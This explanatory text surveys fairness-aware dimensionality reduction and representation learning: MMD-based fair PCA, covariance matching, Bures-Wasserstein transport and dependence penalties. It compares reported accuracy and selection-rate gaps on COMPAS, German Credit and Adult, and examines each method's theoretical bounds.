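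Along the line that joins the clusters, the KS distance between the groups is 0.23. In the plane perpendicular to that line, the groups have identical distributions. Lee and colleagues' method, MBF-PCA, compares whole distributions and found a projection that merged the groups. Projecting onto the perpendicular plane gives parity but keeps only 6% of the total variance, whereas the best two directions keep 97%.

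### Maximum mean discrepancy

MBF-PCA uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between the groups' averages that any function in a chosen class can produce. The class comes from a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. The kernel also makes the MMD easy to compute:

MMD² = average k within the first group + average k within the second group − 2 × average k between the groups.

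Lee and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

A different kernel turns the MMD into a comparison of two moments. Take k(x, y) = (1 + xᵀy)², which expands to 1 + 2xᵀy + (xᵀy)². If x and y come independently from groups with means μ₁ and μ₂ and uncentred second moments M₁ and M₂, the average of k is 1 + 2μ₁ᵀμ₂ + tr(M₁M₂). Substituting this and the corresponding within-group averages gives

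MMD² = 2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖M₁ − M₂‖².

This is zero exactly when the groups have the same mean and the same covariance. Matching two moments is therefore the same as making the MMD zero with a less sensitive kernel.

A Gaussian kernel with a wide bandwidth can be almost as insensitive. In the earlier K-means example, which compared scores of −1 and +1 with a normal distribution, the KS distance is 0.34. The squared MMD is 0.044 when σ is 1, but only 0.00007 when σ is 3. At σ = 3, moving a normal group's mean by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a squared MMD of 0.0008, eleven times as large, although the KS distance is only 0.04. Lee and colleagues set σ to the median distance between people after ordinary PCA, a common rule unrelated to fairness.

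### Results on three datasets

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS (grouped by race), German Credit (by age) and Adult (by sex). They trained a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel, which can learn nonlinear boundaries, on the projected data. The table gives averages over ten random splits for projections onto two directions. The loose and strict versions of MBF-PCA have tolerances of 0.001 and 0.000001.

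| Dataset | Method | Variance kept | Squared MMD | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Ordinary PCA | 39.3% | 0.092 | 64.5% | 0.29 |
| COMPAS | FPCA | 34.4% | 0.011 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| COMPAS | MBF-PCA, loose | 34.0% | 0.005 | 65.4% | 0.12 |
| COMPAS | MBF-PCA, strict | 11.8% | 0.002 | 57.7% | 0.06 |
| German Credit | Ordinary PCA | 11.4% | 0.147 | 76.9% | 0.12 |
| German Credit | FPCA | 7.3% | 0.015 | 71.8% | 0.03 |
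| German Credit | MBF-PCA, loose | 10.2% | 0.018 | 74.5% | 0.05 |
| German Credit | MBF-PCA, strict | 9.4% | 0.016 | 74.1% | 0.02 |
| Adult | Ordinary PCA | 7.8% | 0.349 | 82.0% | 0.20 |
| Adult | FPCA | 3.7% | 0.005 | 77.1% | 0.01 |
| Adult | MBF-PCA, loose | 6.0% | 0.005 | 79.5% | 0.03 |
| Adult | MBF-PCA, strict | 5.8% | 0.005 | 79.1% | 0.01 |

On German Credit and Adult, strict MBF-PCA had about the same selection-rate gap as FPCA and was two points more accurate. On COMPAS, loose MBF-PCA had half the squared MMD of FPCA, but its selection-rate gap was no smaller. Strict MBF-PCA had a smaller gap than FPCA there, but was only about three points more accurate than a constant prediction.

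MBF-PCA kept more variance than FPCA on German Credit and Adult, but its stronger criterion cannot explain this. A projection that equalises whole distributions also equalises means and covariances, so the best projection under FPCA's constraints must keep at least as much variance as the best one under MBF-PCA's. FPCA falls short because it solves an easier problem, with a looser limit on the number of directions, and then keeps only the leading directions of the solution. Lee and colleagues found that the discarded directions held a lot of variance. They also tested both methods on normally distributed groups, where the two criteria are equivalent, and MBF-PCA still kept more variance at a similar MMD.

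The results for ten directions are harder to interpret. On German Credit, the SVM was 99.93% accurate after ordinary PCA, FPCA or loose MBF-PCA, and the selection-rate gap was 12 points each time. When Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues reran the experiments in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023), linear classifiers were only 70% to 75% accurate. The SVM's near-perfect accuracy suggests that it was tested on the same people it was trained on. A classifier that reproduces everyone's label has a gap equal to the difference in base rates, whatever the representation, so these figures are weak evidence about decisions for new people. Strict MBF-PCA lowered the gap to 6 points in the original experiment, but the gap was 12 points in the rerun.

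### Adding covariances to a mean-only method

Kleindessner and colleagues' main method equalises only the group means. It removes the direction that joins the two means and runs ordinary PCA on what remains. A variant, Fair PCA-S, also brings the covariances closer together. It ranks the remaining directions by how much the groups' variances differ along them, keeps those with the smallest differences (50% or 85% of the original number of features), and runs PCA within them.

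On artificial data with two normally distributed groups and very different covariances, the mean-only method left the groups easy to tell apart, while Fair PCA-S hid the difference. On COMPAS, with two directions, Fair PCA-S raised the kernel SVM's selection-rate gap from 11 percentage points to 14 or 15. That dataset has only 11 features, which leaves few directions to choose from.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis*, compared all the approaches on a larger version of Adult, with 31,655 training records. FPCA ran out of memory. The others gave these results with two directions and a kernel SVM:

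| Method | Variance kept | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 6.9% | 82.4% | 0.19 |
| Equal means | 5.7% | 80.6% | 0.07 |
| Equal means, closer covariances (Fair PCA-S, 85%) | 4.1% | 75.5% | 0.00 |
| MBF-PCA, loose | 5.7% | 80.3% | 0.05 |
| MBF-PCA, strict | 5.4% | 79.4% | 0.02 |

About three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a classifier could get close to 75.5% accuracy by predicting a low income for everyone. Fair PCA-S therefore reached parity by removing almost everything useful for the prediction. Strict MBF-PCA kept more than half of ordinary PCA's advantage over that constant prediction and left a gap of only 2 points.

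This is still a weak test of covariance matching, because Fair PCA-S can remove more than the criterion requires. In the earlier example of two inputs with variances of 4 and 1 in one group and 1 and 4 in the other, a projection onto their sum would satisfy the covariance constraint, but Fair PCA-S may discard both directions and therefore the sum. The streaming paper's method has the same weakness. It removes the directions with the largest differences in second moments, and removing 15 of them gave almost the same accuracy and gap as Fair PCA-S. Combining the covariance constraint with MBF-PCA's optimiser would separate the effect of the criterion from that of the method used to meet it, but none of these studies does this.

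### Several normal distributions per group

Describing each group as a mixture of several normal distributions is a compromise between matching one mean and covariance per group and matching the whole distribution. *Local Bures-Wasserstein Transport* (Hoyos-Idrobo, 2019) fits the same number of normal components to each group and pairs them to minimise the total squared distance between paired means. It then moves each pair to a shared midpoint with the affine map described earlier. With one component per group, this is the ordinary map that equalises a single mean and covariance.

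Hoyos-Idrobo tested the method on five datasets, with up to ten components per group. Four describe people, and the fifth describes wines, grouped into red and white. Fairness, assessed with a measure closely related to the KS distance, improved for logistic regression and for gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, although gradient boosting also lost accuracy. Fairness did not improve for random forests or nearest-neighbour classifiers.

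The paper gives no separate results for one component, so it does not show whether extra components made the predictions fairer. The extra components may also fit poorly, because the method requires the same number of components for both groups, and the best number differed between the groups in most of the datasets.

More components do not necessarily bring the groups closer to parity, because the method leaves the share of people in each component unchanged. In the earlier example with two tight clusters, a two-component fit would pair "yes" with "yes" and "no" with "no". These clusters are already in the same places in both groups, so nobody would move, and the 30-point gap would remain. The one-component map did worse, raising the KS distance to 0.50, but full parity would require moving people from one cluster to the other.

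### Dependence penalties in deep networks

*Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents one of two recent methods for deep networks that penalise statistical dependence between the representation and the group. It uses distance covariance, which measures whether people with different attributes also tend to have more distant representations. Distance covariance is zero exactly when the representation and the attribute are independent. Despite its name, it does not compare covariance matrices. It needs no bandwidth and also works for continuous attributes such as age.

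For two groups that make up shares p and q of the population, the definition of the squared distance covariance simplifies to

2p²q²(2D₁₂ − D₁₁ − D₂₂),

where D₁₂ is the average distance between members of different groups, and D₁₁ and D₂₂ are the average distances between two random members of the same group. The expression in brackets is twice the squared MMD for a kernel built from distances. This method therefore also belongs to the MMD family.

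Shi and colleagues prove that the groups' average scores differ by at most

(M/2pq) × distance covariance,

where M limits a norm that is larger for scores that change more sharply. The bound covers every score within that limit, including one that someone trains later on the same representation. The factor 1/(2pq) cancels the group shares inside the distance covariance, so the bound is simply M times the MMD. A decision with a sharp threshold falls outside this class of scores. For such a decision, the bound needs an extra term that measures how well a smoother score can imitate it.

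The experiments cover census records, bank customers, biographies, tweets and celebrity photographs. Deep Fair Learning ranked first or second in 30 of 48 comparisons of accuracy and fairness, and most of the gains remained after Shi and colleagues retrained the final classifier. However, the main experiments apply the penalty within each outcome class, which aims at equal error rates rather than statistical parity. The competing methods named in the summary of results are adversarial methods (Laftr and Cfair) and a linear one, so the ranking does not show what distance covariance adds beyond matching two moments.

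FairSplit divides the dimensions of a representation into a "Fair Space", which the classifier uses, and a "Sensitive Space", which it does not. Training reduces the dependence between the Fair Space and the group, measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), another kernel method. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that the largest distance between two groups' average raw scores is at most

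c · B · √(K·d) · √HSIC,

where K is the number of classes, d is the number of dimensions in the Fair Space, B is the largest weight in the final layer, and c is at most √2 divided by the smallest group's share. The theorem assumes that the final layer is linear.

The HSIC in this theorem uses linear kernels. For two groups with shares p and q, it equals 2p²q²‖μ₁ − μ₂‖². It depends only on the group means, so the guarantee is weaker than the one from matching two moments. Training uses a Gaussian kernel, for which an HSIC of zero implies independence and full parity. But the theorem does not bound the gap when the Gaussian-kernel HSIC is small and positive, as it will be in practice.

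The rule that assigns dimensions to the two spaces also does not detect differences in spread. It assigns a dimension to the Fair Space if its variance within outcome classes is lower than its variance within groups. If the group means are equal, the variance within groups equals the total variance, which is never lower than the variance within classes. The rule therefore favours the Fair Space even if one group varies far more than the other, and only the HSIC penalty can correct the difference. Shkabrii and colleagues report that the balance between fairness and accuracy was stable across smooth kernels and a range of bandwidths.

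### Data, computation and lost accuracy

The stronger criteria can detect small differences only with enough data. For two groups of n people each and a kernel with values of at most 1, the bound that Lee and colleagues use for MBF-PCA puts the estimated MMD within about 7.8/√n of the true value, with 95% probability. The squared MMD of 0.005 on Adult corresponds to an MMD of 0.07. For the bound to be that small, each group would need about 12,500 people, although the actual error is often smaller than the bound.

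This requirement does not grow with the number of features, but the amount of data needed to guarantee the training of a whole network does. In Shi and colleagues' theorem, if the ideal network has bounded first derivatives but no further smoothness, the bound on the excess loss shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(p + 2)), where p is now the number of features. With 768 features, as in the BERT vectors used for biographies, halving the bound would require 2⁷⁷⁰ times as much data. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network in its class, which gradient descent may not do.

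Computing an exact MMD means comparing every pair of people, about 500 million pairs for the 31,655 Adult records. Deep methods reduce this computation by comparing only the people in each batch, which makes the estimates noisier. In Kleindessner and colleagues' tests with 100 features and five directions, FPCA took more than 2,000 seconds and MBF-PCA about 1.3 seconds. With 800 features, MBF-PCA took 43 seconds, while the mean-only method and Fair PCA-S each took less than half a second. FPCA is therefore slow because of its solver, not because it matches covariances. Lee and colleagues' streaming method saves memory by processing the data in blocks, which let it handle full-resolution colour photographs from CelebA on a small desktop computer.

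When base rates differ, parity forces some errors, as in the earlier loan example, but leaving a gap between the groups' selection rates can reduce them. If the base rates differ by b and the selection rates by g, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least b − g. Shi and colleagues cite work by Zhao and Gordon on such limits. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a method that leaves a 20-point gap could have error rates that total 10 points, but full parity raises the minimum to 30. A stronger criterion raises the minimum only if it narrows the gap.

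The minimum matters most for accurate classifiers. On German Credit, the near-perfect predictions imply that base rates differ by about 12 points between age groups, so parity requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 12 points. The linear classifiers in Kleindessner and colleagues' tests already misclassified 25% to 30% of people overall, so this limit alone would not force them to become less accurate.

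### When equal averages are enough

Some applications may not need equal distributions. For the lender in Petrulionyte and colleagues' example, matching the means would be enough. Equal means also give full parity if the groups are normally distributed and already have the same covariance, as Kleindessner and colleagues prove for their method.

Equal means can also reduce gaps in a linear classifier's decisions. On the Adult dataset with ten directions, Kleindessner and colleagues' mean-only method lowered a linear SVM's selection-rate gap from 18 percentage points to 4, while accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.3%. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 18 points to 5 with almost no change in accuracy.

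They also compared their methods with a leading approach that builds the fairness constraint into training. With logistic regression, which is linear, the mean-only method balanced accuracy and fairness similarly but took 0.04 seconds instead of 4.6. Fair PCA-S did worse with logistic regression but was competitive with a kernel SVM. Matching covariances seems more useful when the classifier can exploit nonlinear differences between the groups.

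These studies of fair PCA, transport maps and dependence penalties use benchmark or artificial data, and none reports results from a deployed system.
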